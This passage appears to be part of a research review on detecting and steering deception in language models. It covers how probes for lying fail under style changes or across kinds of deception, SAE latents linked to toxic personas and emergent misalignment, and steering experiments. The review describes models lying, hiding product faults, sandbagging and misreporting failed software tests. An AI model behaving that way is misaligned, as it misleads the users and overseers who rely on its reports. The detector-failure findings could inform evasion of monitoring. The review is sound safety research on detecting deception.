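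Style also affects deception probes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROCs were at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply when the style changed. A summary of the paper on the site Paper Notes lists eight styles, including pirate talk and Shakespearean English, and gives average scores of 0.76 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.49 for the largest. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the probes averaged 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four.

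These recovered probes may still not be detecting deception. According to the same summary, the models answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, despite the instruction to lie, and this did not affect the AUROC. The probes were presumably detecting the instruction, whether or not the model followed it.

### From one kind of deception to another

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. They conclude that these probes capture the intent to deceive, but this doesn't follow. The instruction was the only difference between the two halves of each training set, so its wording would matter just as much if the probes detected what the model had been told to do.

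Their other, more useful finding came from writing instructions for sixteen kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and comparing the resulting probes on ten test sets. The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best of the sixteen for each test set gave 0.797, though that choice used the test answers. In a fairer check, they chose the best probe on half of a test set, and the same probe was also best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new data for each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one for twelve of the sixteen.

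Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on simple lies and tested them on four other kinds. In a deep layer of a Mistral model, an ordinary linear probe scored 0.84 when the model tried to convince someone of a falsehood about itself, such as that it was human, but only 0.13 when the model denied knowing how to do something dangerous. A probe trained on half of the test set for these denials scored 0.95 on the other half, so a signal was available, although this probe read the activations after a follow-up question.

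Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways. But when the model denies that it has dangerous knowledge, its answer is close to what safety training teaches a model to say. A probe that associates deception with bad behaviour would therefore rank the denials as honest even if the model didn't represent the two kinds of lie in opposite ways.

They also tried a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 latents, in case it separated deception from other properties more cleanly. In Gemma-2-27B, probes on the latents did about as well as probes on the activations. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations didn't help either, and wasn't the best choice for any test.

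Smaller models show similar reversals. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a blog post, reports results for five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using the Apollo group's data. On average, probes scored 0.88 to 0.91 on the kind of data they were trained on and 0.468 on other kinds. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored 0.157 to 0.273. The role-play data is free dialogue and the sandbagging data is multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned something about format. Also, the small models only read responses written by the 70-billion-parameter model, so they weren't deceiving anyone themselves.

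### One feature or several

On the optimistic reading, a model has one feature for deception, and researchers have estimated its direction badly because their training data mix it with other properties. On the sceptical reading, "deception" is one label for several features that have little in common inside the model.

A probe can score below chance because of a single feature other than deception, so such scores don't necessarily support the sceptical reading. Suppose a model has one feature that is 1 when it deceives and another that is 1 when it disobeys an instruction, and both are 0 otherwise. If the two always occur together in training, a probe might give deception a weight of 1 and disobedience a weight of 2. On a test where the deceptive answers obey and the honest ones disobey, every deceptive answer scores 1 and every honest one scores 2. The AUROC is then 0, even though the deception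 feature works perfectly.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) offer the best case for optimism in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Their probes, trained on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then took the 100 perpendicular directions along which the role-play activations varied most, and used labelled examples of the target to search for a small set that transferred better. Probes still trained only on role-play, but restricted to about 15 of these directions, scored 0.929 and 0.832, nearly as high as probes trained on the targets.

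In another experiment, a language model chose the directions without any target data. It read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each direction, described the contrast, and judged whether that contrast would apply elsewhere. Its choices raised the score for insider trading to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap, and the score for sandbagging to 0.662, closing 25%.

So role-play data contain information that transfers, but ordinary training gives it too little weight. It is less clear whether this information is the same for each target. The final sets for three targets contained 13, 7 and 14 directions, and only five directions appeared in more than one set, compared with an average of three or four for random sets of those sizes. We might expect this little overlap if each target had its own signal, though different sets of directions can also combine to give a similar probe.

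The unimproved score for sandbagging also needs careful interpretation. The blog post reports 0.157 for the same model, trained and tested on the same kinds of data, but it used a layer about a quarter of the way through the model, while Yoo and Skapars used one about halfway. If that explains the difference, the choice of layer can even determine whether a probe's ranking is reversed.

Kumar rejects the idea of a single direction, partly because the direction along which the activations varied most gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more directions recovered the signal. This is weak evidence, because deception needn't lie along the direction of greatest variation. Kumar's ordinary linear probe, which also uses a single direction, reached 0.998. The failure to transfer between datasets is better evidence, and Kumar found that it was not due only to choosing the wrong layer.

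Some direct evidence suggests that honesty and deception probes respond to several features. When Natarajan and colleagues compared the scores their sixteen probes gave to the same responses, the probes fell into four groups. For example, the probes for evasion, exaggeration and white lies were in the same group, while the counterfeiting probe was in a group by itself. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe that separates falsehoods people once believed from falsehoods they didn't. Its direction is nearly at right angles to that of a truth probe, so a model may represent what a character would accept separately from what is true.

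*AgentDecept* (2026) accounts for the variety of deception by using separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation in reports by AI agents. *Telling FIBS* (2026) instead recommends richer data and more powerful probes to anyone trying to build a universal detector.

To decide between the two readings, researchers would need many kinds of deception that the model itself produced. Within each kind, deceptive and honest responses would have to be equally obedient, equally probable and similar in style. Researchers could then train a probe on all the kinds but one and test it on the one they left out. As they add more kinds to the training data, the score on the omitted kind should approach that of a probe trained on it if there is a single feature, but level off well below that if there are several. A probe that did well after training on every kind would not show that there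 is a single feature, since one probe can detect two separate encodings, as with grammatical number in BERT.

The closest experiment to this one supports the sceptics. Researchers at Anthropic had models lie in 12 settings, then trained the same models to detect half the types of lie and tested them on the rest. The AUROC was 0.95 on the types used in training and about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. But the researchers retrained whole models instead of fitting probes, and those models could have learned shortcuts specific to the training settings.

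The labels also need checking. *Did you lie*, a 2026 study by Alan Cooney and colleagues, used 13 models trained to lie, whose written reasoning gave evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models that had simply been told to lie, as would be expected if the detectors relied partly on the instruction to lie.

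Even a well-balanced set of lies would not test whether a probe responds to intent to deceive. Researchers would need pairs like the message to the manager and the engineer, in which the model writes the same true sentence to someone it will mislead and to someone who knows the facts. A truth probe should give the same reading for both. So should a probe for text about deception, if both prompts mention the missing tests equally often. Only a probe that responds to what the model expects the reader to believe should give different readings.

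## Whether models use their honesty and deception features

Even if a probe gave different readings for the manager and the engineer, this would not show that the model uses the difference. Researchers have looked for evidence of use by intervening on features, starting with those for truth, which is easier to label than deception.

### Adding and subtracting truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked Llama 2 models to judge statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". To find where a model might store the answer, they replaced its activations one at a time with activations from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true. In the model with 13 billion parameters, three groups of activations affected the answer: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and those just before the answer. The first group probably represents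 the city and the third the answer, so they looked for a representation of truth in the second.

In one experiment, researchers found a direction by subtracting a model's average activation for false statements about cities from its average for true ones. They then added this direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish words, and subtracted it from those for true ones. A score of 0 means this had no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident of the wrong verdict as it normally is of the right one. The direction scored 0.77 when added and 0.90 when subtracted. The direction from an ordinary linear probe trained on the same cities scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although both directions worked about equally well for classifying the Spanish statements.

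"Truth" may not be the right label for what Marks and Tegmark changed. They also derived a direction from text that states no facts, by contrasting passages that end in a likely word with passages that end in an unlikely one. This direction scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the Spanish statements. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in those statements, so the intervention may have changed how plausible a statement seemed. Probes trained on likely text did worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability conflict, which is good evidence that the activations carry information beyond plausibility. Repeating the interventions on negated statements, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", would test whether the model uses that information, because the correlation in those statements is −0.89.

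One reason to expect models to use the difference between true and false statements is that it can help them predict later text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Their one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false along a direction.

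But the Llama 2 models were answering a direct question about truth. A model could use a truth feature to answer such a question without using it to decide whether to mislead someone.

### Removing parts of a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer falsely, then gave it sets of statements on six topics to label "True" or "False". Half of the sets were negated. The researchers used a probe built with the method of Bürger and colleagues, which separates the direction for truth from the one for negation. Even under this instruction, the probe distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98).

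The researchers then compared the probe's direction, w, with the 16,384 latents of a published SAE. They ranked the latents in two ways:

- Probe alignment: the size of w·d, where d is the latent's direction. A high value means that the probe's score would change a lot if the latent's value changed.
- Output sensitivity: how much a tiny change in the latent's value would alter the model's preference between "True" and "False", averaged over the statements.

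The two top-16 lists shared only 2 latents, and the two top-200 lists shared 22. Random lists would share about 0.02 and 2.4 on average, so the overlap is small but greater than chance.

Next, they ablated groups of latents. Removing latents that were high on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on whether they removed 16 or 54. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The gap between the shared and probe-only latents was smaller when the researchers ranked latents on one half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared latents then changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing the probe-only ones changed 8.5%.

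This comparison partly builds in its own result. Output sensitivity is an estimate of how much a latent affects the answer, so a group that the researchers chose for high sensitivity should change more answers than a group from which they excluded such latents. Using new statements guards against lucky choices of latents, but not against this. Sensitivity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the latents at the top of that list changed few answers:

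| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 latents high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 latents with the highest output sensitivity | 5.4% |
| 16 latents that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

The fourth row is the most informative. A latent's contribution to the probe's score is its alignment multiplied by its value, so a latent with an alignment of 0.1 and a value of 4 contributes more (0.4) than one with an alignment of 0.5 and a value of 0.1 (0.05). Tiwari and colleagues picked the latents in this row to reproduce the probe's score, without using the model's answers, yet removing them had nearly as large an effect as removing the whole direction. So the model's answers depended on much of what the probe was responding to. Tiwari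 and colleagues conclude, more narrowly, that the probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which latents mattered.

Every row except the last, which covers the whole direction, also depends on the dictionary. Another SAE, or the same one trained with a new seed, might divide the direction differently and produce different groups. The researchers had a related problem when they tried their method on a probe for cheating in computer code in another model. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of that probe's score, and removing the latents most aligned with the probe hardly changed its readings of the real activations.

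The role of the truth latents is less clear. In one run of 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times, and removing 16 shared latents changed 86 of those answers to "False" and only 4 of the 90 "False" answers to "True". The removal did not make the model honest. Its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, which means about 74 of the 90 changes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

At least 70 of the changes were from "True" to "False" on true statements. If the model had been using a signal for truth in order to lie, removing that signal should have produced more answers of "True", because lying about a true statement requires registering that it is true and then answering "False". The latents seem instead to have supported honest answers that the model was still giving despite the instruction. This fits the label "truth" fairly well, but it is evidence about how the model answers correctly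 rather than how it deceives.

A truth probe can also detect what the model is about to say instead of what is true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained on cases where a model answers honestly tracked the truth in middle layers but gave reversed readings in later ones. Detecting the upcoming answer is unlikely to explain the Gemma probe's results, because the probe separated true statements from false ones even though the model answered "True" to most statements.

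### Latents for villains and sarcasm

Researchers have also steered latents whose labels concern bad character. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on the narrow task of writing insecure code. They found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents. They took the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, and steered the original model with each. They kept the ten that produced the most misbehaviour while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Subtracting these latents' directions made the fine-tuned models behave better.

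The strongest of the ten, named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model's answers showed no misalignment at that level.

The effects partly fit the labels. Adding the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors, which makes sense because sarcastic people often say the opposite of what is true. But the ten also include latents labelled "first person narrative" and "misc. fiction/narration", which don't suggest malice. A latent that makes text more like fiction might bring in villains along with other elements of fiction.

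Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered 126 latents in four open models, chosen because their labels suggested jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), manipulation, mockery or similar themes. Of these, 25 produced misaligned answers. As a control, in three of the models they also steered 50 random latents whose activity had risen in the same way. The random latents produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. The labels therefore helped identify latents that produce misaligned answers, even though four out of five of the chosen latents did not.

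The same study suggests that a latent can produce a behaviour without fully explaining why a fine-tuned model shows it. One latent in Gemma 3 27B, "harmful jailbreak persona", raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, while fine-tuning had never produced more than 35%. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the latents that were best at causing misalignment failed to remove it consistently from the fine-tuned models, which therefore seem to misbehave at least partly through another mechanism.

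### Claims of experience

The most disputed case concerns latents labelled as deception features. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told models to keep focusing on their own attention, then asked about their experience. Most of the models they tested nearly always described an experience after this prompt, but almost never did after prompts about Roman history or the concept of consciousness.

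Berg and colleagues then steered Llama 3.3 70B with latents labelled, for example, "acts of deception and dishonesty" and "tactical deception and misdirection methods". After the same kind of prompt, they asked the model whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96% of trials when they suppressed a few of these latents together and in 16% when they amplified them. If claims of experience were role-play, amplifying latents for role-play and deception should produce more such claims. The researchers suggest that the models may instead be role-playing when they deny having experience.

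Nobody can check the model's answer to this question, so the result can't by itself show that the latents control honesty. The researchers ran the same interventions on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. This fits the latents' label, but steering could also cause more mistakes simply by damaging the model. Comparing both scores with those from an unsteered model and from steering unrelated latents at the same strength would help rule that out.

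Another explanation is that the latents affect a trained disclaimer, since developers train many models to deny being conscious. *claude and performative uncertainty*, a forum post about the study, observes that models denied or affirmed experience depending on whether the prompt bypassed that disclaimer. Berg and colleagues reply that the same steering did not make the model produce violent, sexual or other content that safety training discourages, or claim experience after the other prompts. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that suppression weakens safety training in general, but weaker evidence against a link with this particular disclaimer. One of the six latents has a label about concealing an artificial nature during role-play, so amplifying it could make the model talk more about being an AI.

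*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) favours a possibility that Berg and colleagues list among their limitations, that models describe experience by imitating how people write about themselves, without representing this as a performance. The deception latents would then have nothing to respond to. This would explain why a model can claim experience while the latents are suppressed, but not why changing them changes the answer so much.

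A simpler test would be to record the latents' values without changing them. If the denials are deceptive, the latents should be more active when the model denies having experiences than when it claims to have them or when it truthfully denies something else, such as having a body. High values would still not show that the model is conscious, because the model could represent its denial as role-play and be wrong about itself.

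### Steering towards honesty

Other researchers have taken directions from a model's own deceptive answers. *Caught and Corrected*, a company blog post by Glover, describes 48 scenarios in which a model is given an inconvenient fact, such as a fault in a product it is selling, and is then asked about it. The model often lies, even though nothing tells it to. The direction is the difference between the average activations for deceptive and honest answers. For the steering test, the prompt also told the model to hide the problem. The models then answered honestly at most 7% of the time. Steering raised this to between 77% and 99%, while adding a request for honesty to the prompt raised it to at most 11%.

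The effect is large and hard to attribute to obedience, because the steered models disobeyed. It is less certain that the direction represents honesty. In every scenario, honesty means admitting something unwelcome, so the direction might instead control whether the model gives bad news. In one example that suggests this, a battery had lost about 40% of its capacity in six months, and the steered model told the customer that it "degrades completely" and was "unfixable". The grading model rated the reply entirely honest, although it overstated the fault. A useful control would be to steer the model when the battery has no fault and see whether it invents one.

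Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with deception that a scenario only encouraged. For each setting, he found one direction for fabrication and another for omission. The directions from the two settings were similar, with cosines of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, and each could change the model's behaviour in the other setting. In scenarios that encouraged omission, a judge gave the model's answers an average omission score of 49.7 out of 100. Subtracting the direction from instructed omissions lowered this to 17.4, and adding it raised it to 75.5. Some of the effects on fabrication were less specific to the direction used. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of a small set of fabricated answers honest, but random directions did the same for 35%.

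The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Yet at that token, a probe predicted whether an uninstructed model was about to deceive with only 53% accuracy, where chance is 50%. For instructed deception, the difference at that token is the instruction. Adding that direction may therefore work much like telling the model to deceive, which would change the model's behaviour whether or not it normally uses the direction when it deceives without instructions.

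Detectors give mixed evidence about how much instructed and uninstructed deception share. Luikham's best probe trained on instructed deception was 89% accurate on uninstructed deception. A detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies in an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% in a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper describes the missed lies as subtle.

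In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), this kind of steering, applied before an AI agent's decision, also made some dishonest runs honest, though stronger steering produced more invalid outcomes. The researchers labelled the runs by what the agent did and don't treat their directions as evidence of intent.

### One cause for several kinds of deception

If a model has a single deception feature, that feature should be a causal common factor in Davies's sense, helping to produce every kind of deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes three kinds: fabrication, omission, and pragmatic distortion, its term for statements that are true but misleading.

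Suppose researchers find a direction using only false answers, then remove it while a model reports on failed software tests. They could compare these cases:

| What the model writes without the intervention | One deception feature | A feature for false statements only |
|---|---|---|
| "Every test passed", though it has worked out that some failed | Reports the failures | Reports the failures |
| A summary that leaves out the failures | Reports the failures | No change |
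| "Every test in the final run passed", to a manager who doesn't know that some tests are missing | Mentions the missing tests | No change |
| The same sentence, to the engineer who asked for their removal | No change | No change |
| "Every test passed", because it misread the log | No change | No change |

The first three cases test whether the feature is shared, and the last two test whether it is a feature for deception. A direction that controlled how readily the model gives bad news could pass the first three, but removing it would probably also make the model tell the engineer about missing tests the engineer already knew about.

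Adding the feature should have matching effects. The model might lie when someone asks directly about failures and leave them out when nobody asks. A direction for falsehood would make it write false statements in both situations. The direction's values without steering should also be high in the first three cases and low in the last two, since steering might otherwise create deception by a route the model doesn't normally use.

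The comparison between the manager and the engineer matters because an output can look deceptive without any deceptive mechanism behind it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, but it doesn't choose the denial for its effect on what anyone believes. He proposes testing whether a model favours a falsehood more when misleading someone brings an advantage, such as denying a trade to protect its gains, than when it brings none, such as admitting to a trade it never made. In his experiments with two families of open models, he found evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. A deceptive mechanism should show this kind of sensitivity,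 but the finding doesn't identify a feature responsible for it.

None of these studies has run the whole test. Glover comes closest, with separate directions for concealment, falsehood and minimisation. Steering against any one of them reduced deception in general, not just its own kind. A shared feature would produce this result, but the directions would overlap even if the model had separate features, because all three came from the same answers in the same scenarios, and a single answer could conceal, minimise and state a falsehood at once. Glover also didn't include a reader who already knew the facts.

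Luikham treated fabrication and omission separately. He tested whether each direction worked across settings, but not whether a fabrication direction also reduced omissions. He had also planned to include distortion, but had difficulty getting the model to produce it without instructions. Berger got models to choose true but misleading statements by instructing them to, and he trained probes without changing the activations.

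The test could also fail because the model has no feature specific to deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) detects lies with a direction that separates questions the model can answer from questions nobody can answer. If the model denies knowing something but the direction indicates that it does know, the denial is probably a lie. The model could produce such a lie by combining a feature for what it knows with whatever makes it write the denial. Removing either might stop the lie, but neither would be a deception feature, and deceiving by omission might depend on a different combination.
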